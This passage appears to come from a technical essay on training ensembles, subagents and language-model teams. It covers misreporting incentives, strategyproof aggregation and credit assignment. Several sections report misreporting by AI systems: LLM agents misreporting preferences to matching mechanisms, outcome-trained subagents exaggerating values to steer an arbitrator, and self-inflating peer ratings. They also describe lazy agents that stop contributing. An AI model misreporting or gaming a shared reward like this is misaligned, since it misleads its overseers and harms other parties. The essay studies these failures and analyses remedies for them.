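Language models can also misreport without being trained to, by reasoning about the rules in their instructions. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave model agents full information about everyone's preferences and had them report their own to a procedure that paired them with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported got better partners, partly by leaving others with worse ones. Under a procedure that is harder to exploit, misreporting often backfired. So far there is only a test design for voting. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) specifies 600 elections in which a program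 can check every possible ballot, but it reports no results from language models.

### Where different targets could come from

Ensemble members are more likely to have different targets when several parties contribute to one system, each with its own data or preferences. A developer who builds an ensemble to answer one question has no reason to give its members different targets. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained ordinary predictors by gradient descent through a plain mean, each towards its own target. The closest studies involve several parties contributing to one shared model. In those studies, the researchers choose the exaggeration by hand and measure whether it benefits the party that exaggerates.

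Members can have different targets because they train on different data. In federated learning, several clients train a common model without pooling their data. Each computes a gradient on its own examples, and a server averages the gradients. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients and a model with a single parameter. The first client's loss is lowest at 0 and the third's at 2, and honest training settles at 1.25. If the first client triples its gradients, training settles at 0.94, which lowers that client's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises the third client's from 3.69 to 5.39.

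They then tried this with real networks and three clients, one of which multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor. This helped the exaggerating client in recognising handwritten characters and predicting the next letter in Shakespeare, but barely helped in classifying the sentiment of tweets. The effects were smaller when the server took the median of each component of the gradient instead of the mean. Charging clients for sending larger gradients than the others removed the advantage. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) models self-interested agents that use the same tactic and also add noise to make the others' models worse.

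Members can also have different targets because they have separate reward models. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that each submit a reward model to a provider, which tunes one language model to maximise the groups' total reward while keeping it close to the original. They prove that, whatever the others report, a group can gain by understating its reward for its least favourite response, provided that it prefers some responses to others and its true reward for every response is above zero.

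In their experiments with Llama 2, one group valued harmless answers and the other humorous ones. The more a group exaggerated its preferences by moving its reported scores away from the other group's, the better the resulting model served it. A second pair of groups, which valued the quality and the faithfulness of summaries, could gain in the same way. To save computation, the researchers chose the best model for each set of reports from a fixed collection of blends instead of training a new one. Charging each group for the harm its report caused the others made honest reporting the best strategy again.

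The groups may also be people who label data. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeller claims a strong preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

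With k labellers, any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy for the group, because choosing among arbitrary policies is like choosing among candidates, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a policy can adjust each feature of its responses independently. The choice then resembles setting several separate numbers, and a median works again. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences, takes the median for each feature and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. A labeller can still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as the amount of data grows.

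## Subagents with their own rewards that report values to an arbitrator

In the affine game, members with different targets train on the outcome, which is enough to produce manipulation. Subagents with conflicting rewards can behave very differently if each one trains only to predict its own return, because the incentive to manipulate depends on the loss that trains the report.

### Adding up the subagents' values

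*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from several simpler subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function and learns its own action values. In every state, each subagent reports a value for every possible action to an arbitrator, which picks the action whose values have the largest sum. The agent's overall reward is the sum of the subagents' rewards.

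Splitting a task this way can make it much smaller. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to distinguish 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. If one subagent looks for food and ignores the wolf, and another avoids the wolf and ignores the food, each has to distinguish only 25² = 625. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits a single reward into channels, which needn't be separate goals, and learns a value function for each. The weighted sum of the channels restores the original reward.

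Suppose that subagents A and B value two actions as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 7 |

The arbitrator goes right, although A would prefer left. If each subagent only recommended an action, the arbitrator would get one vote for each action and couldn't tell that B has three times as much at stake. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes rules that instead give control to a single subagent. Top-Q picks the subagent with the highest value for any action, which here is A, so the agent goes left and the total return is 5 instead of 7. W-learning picks the subagent that would lose most if its preferred action weren't taken, which here is B, so the agent goes right. Rules of this kind can't choose a compromise action that no subagent ranks first.

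### Predicting what the arbitrator will do

The values have to come from somewhere, and an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. Sarsa, a standard learning rule named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the next action that the agent really takes. If the arbitrator picks action a′ in the next state s′, subagent i trains its value towards

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

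where rᵢ is its own reward and γ is the discount factor. Adding these targets over all the subagents gives r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the total reward and Q is the sum of the reported values. This is the same target that a single learner would use for the total reward.

The arbitrator picks the action a′ with the largest sum, so Q(s′, a′) is the maximum of Q over all actions. When the subagents' values stop changing, their sum therefore satisfies the equation that defines the optimal values for the total reward. Russell and Zimdars conclude that local Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues prove a similar result in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for a rule they call empathic planning, in which each subagent predicts its return under the arbitrator's best current choices. Their proof requires every subagent to see the full state, so the guarantee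 is lost when subagents see only part of it to reduce the number of states they must learn. For example, a food subagent that can't see the wolf can't predict when the arbitrator will flee the wolf.

A and B still conflict. Each subagent's reports affect what the arbitrator does, and thus the rewards the subagent later receives, so the subagent has an incentive to exaggerate. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the update keeps this incentive hidden, because it takes the reward and the next action as given and changes only the prediction.

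Prediction training even corrects exaggerated values. If A's value for left starts at 8, the sum for left is 8 and the arbitrator goes left. A then receives its actual reward for left, which is 5, and training on the squared error moves its value from 8 towards 5.

Values that are too low don't correct themselves as reliably. If B's value for right starts at 0, the arbitrator compares 5 for left with 4 for right and chooses left, so B never learns that right is worth 3. The agent has to try other actions occasionally to discover such errors.

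### The illusion of control

Q-learning, an equally common rule, replaces the next action's value with the highest value available:

rᵢ + γ maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a)

Q-learning computes each subagent's values as if that subagent alone controlled all later actions. This is reasonable for an agent that has one reward and chooses its own actions, but usually wrong for a subagent, because the arbitrator chooses. The mistake is known as the illusion of control. In any state, the sum of the subagents' maximum values is never lower than the maximum of their summed values, and it is higher whenever no single action is best for all of them. Q-learning therefore overstates the value of states in which the subagents disagree about the best action.

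Laroche and colleagues show how badly this can go. Suppose an agent can take food, which is worth 1 to A, take water, which is worth 1 to B, or wait. Taking either one ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.9, local Q-learning gives these values:

| | Food | Water | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

A calculates its value for waiting as if the agent will take the food next, and B as if it will take the water, but the agent can't do both. The arbitrator waits, faces the same choice again and waits forever, so neither subagent ever receives a reward. With two equal rewards, this happens at any discount factor above 0.5. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because waiting scores strictly higher than the other options.

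Local Sarsa escapes this trap. As long as the arbitrator keeps waiting, training moves each subagent's value for waiting towards 0.9 times its current value, so it shrinks towards zero until food or water has the largest sum. Once the arbitrator settles on food, for example, waiting is worth 0.9 to A and 0 to B, and that total of 0.9 is less than the 1 for taking the food now.

Laroche and colleagues saw the same paralysis in a simplified Pac-Man game. The maze held up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts, and the player earned 1 for each fruit and lost 10 when a ghost touched it. Each possible fruit position had its own subagent. With Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. A discount factor of 0.4 made the player nearly optimal by shrinking the imagined future rewards, but it also made distant fruit hard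 to detect when the rewards were noisy. Empathic planning was nearly optimal at 0.9 and performed much better with noisy rewards, although its fruit subagents couldn't see the full state and it had some trouble collecting the last fruits.

Under a third rule, every subagent assumes that all future actions are random. Because the subagents share this assumption, the sum of their values correctly predicts the total return under random play, and the agent doesn't get stuck. The overstatement in Q-learning thus comes from subagents assuming different futures. Random play near a ghost is dangerous, though, so the player in the experiment was too cautious to collect all the fruit in most games.

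The illusion of control looks a lot like manipulation, even though the Q-learning target contains no term for how a report affects the arbitrator. A subagent reports more than it will receive, which changes the arbitrator's choice and may leave another subagent worse off. But the overstatement can also hurt the subagent that makes it. In the waiting example, A would do better to report 0 for waiting. The sum for waiting would drop to 0.9, food and water would tie for the highest sum at 1, and A would have a chance of getting its reward. Training that rewarded A for the effect of its reports would therefore lower its report for waiting, while Q-learning keeps it at 0.9.

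### Training reports on the return they bring about

Now suppose that training changes A's reports to increase A's actual return. If both A and B report honestly, the agent goes right and A gets 4. If A reports 8 for left while B stays honest, the sums are 8 for left and 7 for right, so the agent goes left. A's return rises to 5, B's falls from 3 to 0, and the total falls from 7 to 5. Outcome training therefore reinforces the report of 8, which prediction training would reduce.

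The arbitrator could apply softmax to the sums and go left with the resulting probability p, which makes its choice smooth enough for gradient training. A's expected return is then 4 + p, and the slope of that return with respect to A's report for left is p(1 − p). At the honest reports, p is about 0.12 and the slope is about 0.1. The slope is always positive, so training keeps raising A's report however far it is from A's true value.

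If B trains in the same way, its gradient is three times as large as A's, because B has 3 at stake and A has 1. With equal learning rates and no limits on the reports, right's lead over left grows, so the agent makes the best choice even though all the reports are false. But if reports must lie between 0 and 10, both subagents end up reporting 10 for their favourite action and 0 for the other. The sums then tie, and a coin toss decides, which gives an average total of 6. The reports no longer show which subagent has more at stake.

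In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained both kinds of report. Their subagents were ethical theories, each weighted by the designer's credence in it, and the tasks were small simulated trolley problems. In one, a trolley is about to hit X people, where X is between 1 and 10. The theories score the options as follows.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
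|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Under a method called Nash voting, each theory was a network trained by reinforcement learning to increase its own return. Each network cast votes for or against each action from a limited budget, and the agent took the action with the largest weighted total. The networks learned to vote tactically. The agent took the option preferred by whichever theory had more credence, and it almost never diverted the trolley, even where that was an obvious compromise. In a simpler problem with two options, the number of people at risk made no difference to the result.

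The alternative, variance voting, used values learned with a form of local Sarsa as the reports, after scaling them to a common spread. The agent diverted the trolley when the two theories had similar credence, and did so more readily as X rose. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss, because the two methods also differ in their budgets and scaling. Each variant ran only once, and Nash voting was often unstable.

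Two further experiments support the tactical explanation. When the networks trained without knowing which theory they would face, some compromises appeared. When they had to spread one vote budget over two trolley problems in a row, they saved votes in the first if few people were at risk, since the second was likely to matter more. So outcome-trained reports can carry some information about stakes if votes are scarce enough.

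Nash voting also avoided the illusion of control. In another problem, the agent can push the man only after lying to a guard. With local Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which each theory ranks below some other option. The utilitarian values for lying assumed that a push would follow, but deontology then outvoted utilitarianism. With local Sarsa or Nash voting, the agent almost never did this. A subagent trained on outcomes has to learn what the arbitrator will really do, because its return depends on the arbitrator's choices. Being able to predict those choices can help the subagent report its values accurately or manipulate the arbitrator.

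### Charging for the effect on others

A penalty can remove the incentive to misreport. When A's report of 8 switches the choice from right to left, B loses 3. Subtracting the same amount from A's reward leaves A with 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 4 for an accurate report.

The general rule charges each subagent the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total value, as measured by their reports. If A is honest, the rule charges it nothing, because B alone would also have gone right. It charges B 1, because A alone would have gone left and loses 1 when the agent goes right. B still gains 2 after the charge, compared with 0 if it had let the agent go left.

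After the charge, a subagent's net return equals its own true value for the chosen action plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that the subagent can't affect. If the subagent reports its true values, the arbitrator chooses the action that maximises this return, so the subagent can't do better by lying. Sun and colleagues used this kind of charge. It has to be part of the reward that trains the subagent, because a charge that the arbitrator only records wouldn't change any gradient.

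The argument covers a single decision. Over many steps, a subagent's value for an action depends on later choices and charges, which depend on future reports.

### Societies of bidding actions

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) uses auctions to tackle the problem of many steps. Unlike the subagents of Russell and Zimdars, each subagent represents an action instead of a goal and earns something only when it acts. In every state the subagents bid for the right to act in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This price is the same charge as before, since the second-highest bid is the value that the next bidder forgoes.

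A single auction of this kind is strategyproof, like the median. Suppose acting is worth 2 to one subagent and 1 to another. The first wins with an honest bid and pays 1, and a higher bid wouldn't change what it wins or pays. The second could win only by bidding more than 2, and would then pay 2 for something worth 1.

To connect the steps, the winner sells the state it produces to the next winner. Its net return is

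reward + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid in this state)

Chang and colleagues prove that if each subagent bids the optimal action value for the whole society, the subagents are in equilibrium and the society acts optimally. This guarantee is weaker than in a single auction, because bidding honestly is best for a subagent only if the others do too.

This market can go wrong in two ways. First, the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so a subagent that faces little competition can bid far too much without paying more. Its inflated bid makes the previous state look valuable, which Chang and colleagues compare to a market bubble. Second, the auction has equilibria in which the subagent with the lower value wins. For example, if the subagent with a value of 1 bids 100 and the one with a value of 2 bids 0, neither can gain by changing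 its bid alone.

The remedy is to give every subagent a clone. The highest and second-highest honest bids are then equal, so buyers pay what sellers receive, and a subagent that overbids faces a rival with the same value. In theory, the bad equilibrium still exists, since one subagent could bid 100 while the other three bid 0. Experiments would have to test whether training avoids it.

The simplest experiment had one state and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers randomly removed some subagents in each round so that all of them sometimes won. They compared cloned Vickrey auctions with uncloned ones, auctions in which winners paid their own bids, and a version with no price. The cloned Vickrey bidders bid closest to their true values and produced the best policy. Uncloned bids were more scattered because a bidder with no close rival loses nothing by bidding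 slightly above or below its true value. Without a price, a subagent with a positive reward has no reason to limit the value it reports, as with A's report of 8.

In a second experiment, the society had to move along a chain of states to reach a reward of 0.8 at the end. The results depended on the exact payments.

| What the seller receives and the buyer pays | Without clones | With clones |
|---|---|---|
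| Both the second-highest bid | Bids close to zero | Bids closest to the optimal values, fastest learning |
| Both the highest bid | Bids close to zero | Positive bids along the chain, further from the optimal values |
| Seller the highest, buyer the second-highest | Bubble | Bubble |

In the bubbles, the subagent for moving left outbid the one for moving right, even though the reward was on the right. In theory, clones should have prevented this, but the networks drew their bids at random from a learned distribution, so a clone's bid rarely matched the original's exactly. Making the seller receive what the buyer paid fixed the problem.

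The method also worked on somewhat harder tasks. One society learned to classify rotated and shifted handwritten digits by choosing two transformations in a row before a fixed classifier received the image. It earned an average return of 0.933 out of 1. Another learned to open a door and reach a goal. When the researchers moved the reward to a different goal, this society adapted faster than a single network that chose among the same skills.

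These auctions don't settle the dispute between A and B, because they assume that a subagent gains and loses nothing when it doesn't act. But B loses 3 when the agent goes left, whichever subagent caused it. Subagents with their own goals need the more general charge, which Chang and colleagues didn't test.

### Rewards on different scales

Adding values makes sense only if the subagents measure them in the same units. If A's designer had multiplied all of A's rewards by ten, A would honestly report 50 for left and 40 for right. The sums would be 50 and 43, and the agent would go left. This has the same effect as a lie, even though A's preferences haven't changed and its predictions are accurate. Charges don't help, because they encourage each subagent to report its reward truthfully in whatever units its designer chose.

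Simpkins and Isbell tested this with the rabbit. One subagent earned 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 for each step without finding any, while the other lost 1 for meeting the wolf and earned 0.1 for each step without meeting it. They trained both with local Sarsa, added the subagents' values and judged the rabbit by a separate score. Multiplying the wolf subagent's rewards by ten clearly lowered the rabbit's score. This matters if different programmers write the subagents and someone else later combines them.

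The obvious fix is to rescale the reports. Variance voting does this by subtracting each theory's average value and dividing by the typical spread of its values. When Ecoffet and Lehman multiplied one theory's rewards by ten, the agent's choices changed a lot under a plain weighted sum but not under variance voting. But they found a different weakness in variance voting when they added a "doomsday" action that both theories rejected, utilitarianism far more strongly. The agent never took this action, but its presence widened the spread of the utilitarian values, so the rescaling shrank all the other utilitarian preferences. As a result, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously intervened.

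Rescaling wouldn't stop a subagent trained on outcomes from misreporting its values, either. Suppose its true values for three actions are 5, 4 and 0. After division by their standard deviation, its favourite leads the next action by 0.46. If it reports 5, 0 and 0 instead, the lead is 2.12. Rescaling removes the gain from exaggerating all the values together, but the subagent can still gain by hiding that the second action is nearly as good as the first.

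There is no perfect repair. As Simpkins and Isbell recount, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas showed in 2006 that the problem is a version of Arrow's theorem about voting. With three or more actions, no arbitrator can

- handle every possible set of subagents
- choose an action that all of them prefer
- ignore the scale of each subagent's values
- compare two actions without being swayed by a third
- avoid making one subagent a dictator.

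The doomsday action violates the fourth condition, which also guards against subagents changing the result by misreporting how they rank a third action.

Simpkins and Isbell drop the last condition and make the arbitrator a benevolent dictator. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, has its own reward and learns which subagent to put in charge in each state. It never adds the subagents' values, so multiplying the wolf rewards by ten did no harm, and it worked equally well with subagents trained by Q-learning. However, the designer has to write an extra reward that specifies how to trade off food and safety, and the agent again can't choose a compromise that no subagent rates highest. Gupta and colleagues make such compromises possible again by having the arbitrator learn a weight for each subagent's values from the overall reward. They found that this also worked with mismatched reward scales, and they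 kept local Q-learning despite the illusion of control because it can reuse old experience more easily.

Another approach is to rank the subagents. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a minor goal with large rewards can outweigh an important one when the arbitrator adds values. In their method, the most important subagent first excludes every action it values below its best by more than a set tolerance, and the less important ones choose among the rest. If B comes first with a tolerance of 1, it excludes left, which it values 3 below its best action, and A can't change that even by reporting 800.

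If A comes first with the same tolerance, both actions are allowed, because A values right only 1 less than left, and B then chooses right. But if A were trained on outcomes, it could report 8 for left, which would make right look 4 worse and rule it out. Rietz and colleagues train the values to predict returns under the arbitrator's own policy, so their method doesn't reward this misreporting.

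## One shared reward for all members

Subagents with conflicting rewards can gain by misreporting unless a penalty or constraint prevents it. Giving every member the group's reward removes this conflict, but each member must still learn its own part from a reward that depends on all of them.

### The policy gradient with a common reward

Let J be the group's expected reward. Member k picks an action aₖ with probability πₖ(aₖ), which depends on its parameters θₖ, and the group then receives a reward R. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, write out the resulting policy gradient for teams of language models. In its simplest form, the slope of J with respect to θₖ is

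E[R × ∂ log πₖ(aₖ)/∂θₖ]

where E is the average over many attempts. Training samples an action, finds the direction in parameter space that makes this action more likely, and takes a step whose size depends on the reward. Most methods first subtract a baseline from R, such as the average reward, so that actions with below-average results become less likely. A baseline that doesn't depend on the member's own action leaves the average gradient unchanged.

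If the members have separate parameters, each member's gradient is one part of the gradient of J, so J increases when they all take small steps at once. As in joint training, no member can gain at another's expense, so training can't reward manipulation. But the policy gradient also works with votes and other aggregators that pass back no useful gradient.

The drawback is that every member receives the same R, regardless of its own contribution. Suppose three members vote on a yes-or-no question, and the first is wrong while the other two are right. The group receives a reward of 1, and without a baseline the update makes the first member's wrong answer more likely. Such errors in the update average out only over many samples.

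### Votes that decide the result

Suppose that each of the other two members is right with independent probability 0.8. If the first member is right, the group fails only when both others are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If the first member is wrong, the group needs both others to be right, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. If the first member's accuracy is p, the group's accuracy is therefore

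0.96p + 0.64(1 − p) = 0.64 + 0.32p

The slope of 0.32 is the probability that the other two members split, 2(0.8)(0.2). In the remaining 68% of cases they agree, and the first member's answer doesn't change the result. A member trained alone would have a slope of 1 on every question. Under the shared reward, training pushes a member to be right when its vote decides the result, which depends on how accurate the others are.

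| Accuracy of each of the others | Chance that they split |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 |

Suppose the first member has limited capacity and can gain either 10 percentage points of accuracy on questions of the first kind or 2 points on an equal number of questions of the third kind. If it were answering alone, the 10-point gain would be better. But that gain raises the group's accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the 2-point gain raises it by 1, so the shared reward favours the 2-point gain. This makes the group more accurate than the other choice would, even though the member itself is less accurate.

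On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote never rewards a member for being wrong, because the slope of the shared reward with respect to a member's accuracy is the probability that the other members split evenly, which can't be negative. A mean can reward a wrong answer, because one member's error can offset another's. The slope for a vote can still be zero. In an ensemble of three, if two members always make the same mistakes, they never split, and the third gets no signal on average, however bad its answers are.

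In large groups, the signal comes only from close votes. Among 101 members that are each right half the time, the other 100 split evenly in about 8% of cases. If each is right 80% of the time, an even split happens less than twice in 100 billion votes. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes the same pattern for votes among samples from a single model. The gradient is large when the correct answer is close to winning and vanishes when it is almost certain to win or lose. A model that almost never finds the correct answer therefore can't start learning. The paper's remedy is to require a smaller share of the votes early in training, for example 10%.

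### Subtracting the group's result without the member

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, point out that in a large group, everything else that affects the shared reward may swamp the effect of one member's action. They propose giving each member the difference it makes:

Dₖ = G(all members) − G(all members except k)

where G is the group's result. They named this the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film, but most people now call it a difference reward. It has the same form as the charge that removes a subagent's incentive to misreport, except that it uses measured results instead of reported values.

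The subtracted term doesn't depend on member k's action, so an action raises Dₖ exactly when it raises G. Wolpert and Tumer call rewards with this property "factored". A plain shared reward is also factored, but the difference reward has higher learnability, their term for how strongly a reward responds to the member's own action compared with everyone else's.

In the three-member vote, suppose a coin toss settles ties when only two members vote. The first member's difference reward is then 0.5 if the others split and it is right, −0.5 if they split and it is wrong, and 0 if they agree. The slope of its expected reward against its accuracy is still 0.32, so its incentive is unchanged, but its updates can be much less noisy. If the member is right 80% of the time and has one parameter, which sets its log odds of being right, the variance of a single update is about 11 times lower than with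 the raw shared reward, and 3.6 times lower than if training subtracts only the average reward.

In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on 60 learners that each choose which nights of the week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors adds y × exp(−y/c) to the group's total, so a night can be too empty or too crowded. If each learner goes once a week and c is 3, the best arrangement puts three visitors on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. The seventh night is badly overcrowded, but none of the 42 could improve the total by moving to another night.

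The researchers ran six versions, in which learners made from one to six visits a week. The plain shared reward performed poorly in all of them, even though it is what the designers wanted to maximise. Difference rewards, which subtract the result the group would get with one member replaced, did better, but how well they did depended on the replacement. An average visitor worked well in every version, while someone who comes every night worked badly when the learners made few visits.

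Difference rewards need not add up to the group's result. If all three voters are right, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three get 0 even though the group succeeded. Shapley values avoid this by averaging a member's contribution over all the smaller groups it could have joined, including the empty one. They take a lot of computation, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes them as intractable for large industrial teams.

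Shapley values also change each member's incentive. The slope of the vote's accuracy with respect to a member's own accuracy is 1 when the member votes alone, 0.5 in a pair and 0.32 in the full group. The Shapley value averages these slopes to about 0.61, which moves the member's incentive part of the way back towards being right everywhere. A fairer division of credit therefore doesn't necessarily give the group a better training signal.

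### Learning summands of a team value

Another approach is to learn how to divide the team's value among its members. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) gave each member a network that scores its possible actions based on what it has observed. The sum of the members' scores for their chosen actions estimates the team's action value. Training compares this sum with a target computed from the team's reward, and the gradient passes back through the sum to every member. After training, each member can act alone by choosing its highest-scoring action, and these choices together maximise the sum.

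Unlike the subagents of Russell and Zimdars, these members have no rewards of their own to predict. Suppose the first member's numbers are 3 for lifting a box and 1 for waiting, and the second's are 2 and 4. The best total is 3 + 4 = 7. If we add 100 to both of the first member's numbers and subtract 100 from both of the second's, the first has 103 and 101, and the second has −98 and −96. Both members still choose the same actions and the total is still 7, so training doesn't favor either version. Jointly trained members can drift apart for the same reason, though here the drift doesn't affect what the team does.

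A constant can move between members only if it applies to all of a member's actions. Adding 100 to lifting alone would change the total for lifting, and training would correct it. So only the gap between the numbers for a member's two actions, not the level of either one, carries information about the team's result.

Even the gaps are only a best fit when the team's value isn't a sum. Suppose the team earns 1 if both members lift and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations appear equally often in training. The closest sum predicts 0.75 when both lift, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. Split evenly, that gives each member 0.375 for lifting and −0.125 for waiting. No outcome has a negative reward, so −0.125 can't be an accurate estimate of anyone's return. Both members still choose to lift, because lifting has the higher value.

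The learned split can look sensible. In one game tested by Sunehag and colleagues, two players fetch objects and return them for a team reward. One player's number spiked just before it delivered an object, while the other's stayed fairly flat, even though the reward did not identify who had delivered it. Across seven tasks, value decomposition clearly beat both a single central controller and separate learners that each trained on the team's reward.

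### Why members become lazy

The central controller sometimes left one player active and the other idle, which Sunehag and colleagues call the "lazy agent" problem. In their example, a football team is rewarded for goals. The team scores less often when a weaker player shoots than when a stronger one does, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets better at it.

The weaker player stands still because it follows the group's gradient into a local optimum. This differs from ordinary free riding, in which a member saves itself effort and still shares in what the others produce. A purely shared reward has no individual penalty for effort, so the weaker player gains nothing by standing still that the stronger one doesn't gain too. A member can also stall because the others already decide every result. Idleness can benefit a member only if something else in the loss favours it, such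 as a penalty on long answers.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports laziness in a team of two language-model agents. One agent planned and monitored the work, and the other carried out the steps. Both used the same weights with different instructions, and every turn received credit for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the prediction of the next message changed.

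The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at the start of training, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or summarised what the planner had written. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the team scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Instructions to avoid trivial replies raised this to 75.6%. A 7-billion-parameter team averaged 52.0% over seven benchmarks, while a single agent trained on the same kind of reward averaged 55.1%.

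Zhang and colleagues blame the laziness partly on the loss, which divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns. Each turn of a successful two-turn conversation gets three times the weight of a turn in a successful six-turn one, and early in training the lazy conversations were shorter. But each turn of a failed two-turn conversation is also penalized three times as much as a turn in a failed six-turn one, although Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the two effects should roughly cancel, so the division alone doesn't explain the laziness.

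Their experiments are better evidence. They removed the division, added a bonus for influence, and rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when this helped. The 7-billion-parameter team then averaged 58.4%, and both agents' influence grew during training. Putting the division back lowered the score on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 47.9%, while removing the influence bonus lowered it to 45.3%.

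An influence bonus rewards each agent for how much its message changes the next one, for better or worse, so the reward is no longer shared. If the two agents had separate weights, each could have an incentive to be influential instead of helpful. Here the agents share weights and are still rewarded for the final answer, which limits the risk.

### Credit rules for language-model teams

Li and colleagues tried difference rewards on a team in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit was the team's result minus the result when the Solver worked alone. The Solver's credit combined the two results, because without a Solver there is no answer to score. The accuracies below come from runs in which both agents started from the same model.

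| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, difference reward | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small. AMC23, a set of competition problems, has only 40 questions, so its larger gains and losses are four to six questions each. Each setting ran once, and the difference reward used extra computation. Under a different training method, an Olmo 3 team scored lower on MATH500 with difference rewards (84.4%) than with the shared reward (87.0%).

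Li and colleagues say that difference rewards discourage free riding because a redundant Thinker gets no credit. But they also prove that subtracting the result the ensemble would get without the member leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A redundant Thinker's undeserved rewards already average out under the shared reward, so the subtraction can help only by reducing noise. In the proof, they compare the subtraction with using no baseline, but they trained with GRPO, which already subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same question. This may be why the gains are small.

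GRPO also divides by the spread of those rewards, a step the proof doesn't cover. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes another rule that computes the average and spread separately for each agent, because sharing them across agents can make training unstable when the agents' rewards differ.

A second credit rule from Li and colleagues can easily let manipulation return. After each answer, the Thinker and Solver rate their own and each other's contributions. The agent with the higher combined rating gets a slightly larger reward for a right answer and a slightly larger penalty for a wrong one. If self-ratings and peer ratings count equally and both agents rate every contribution 0.5, each gets half the credit. If the Thinker instead rates itself 1 and the Solver 0, its share rises to 0.75 and the Solver's falls to 0.25.

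If training also covers the ratings, it rewards an agent for rating itself highly and its partner poorly whenever the answer is likely to be right. The adjustment is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may be exploitable. In their tests, this rule did about as well as the others.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced a message instead of removing it. When agents communicate only through recorded text, a program can return to any point in the record, insert a different message and let the rest of the team finish. The credit for a message is the average result with that message minus the average result with the alternatives at the same point. Removing an agent gives the later agents an input they wouldn't normally see. Chen and colleagues show that this shifts the credit of every alternative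 at that point by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but can make comparisons between agents inaccurate.

They trained a two-agent team based on Qwen3-4B, using eight complete results per question for every method. On MATH500, averaged over five training runs, replacing messages gave 82.8% accuracy, a shared score for the whole conversation gave 74.5%, and a network that predicts values gave 69.3%. Part of this gap may come from the limit of 512 tokens (roughly, word pieces) per answer. With a limit of 2,048, replacing messages raised accuracy across four benchmarks by 2.3 percentage points from the untrained team, the value network raised it by 1.2, and training on the shared score became unstable.

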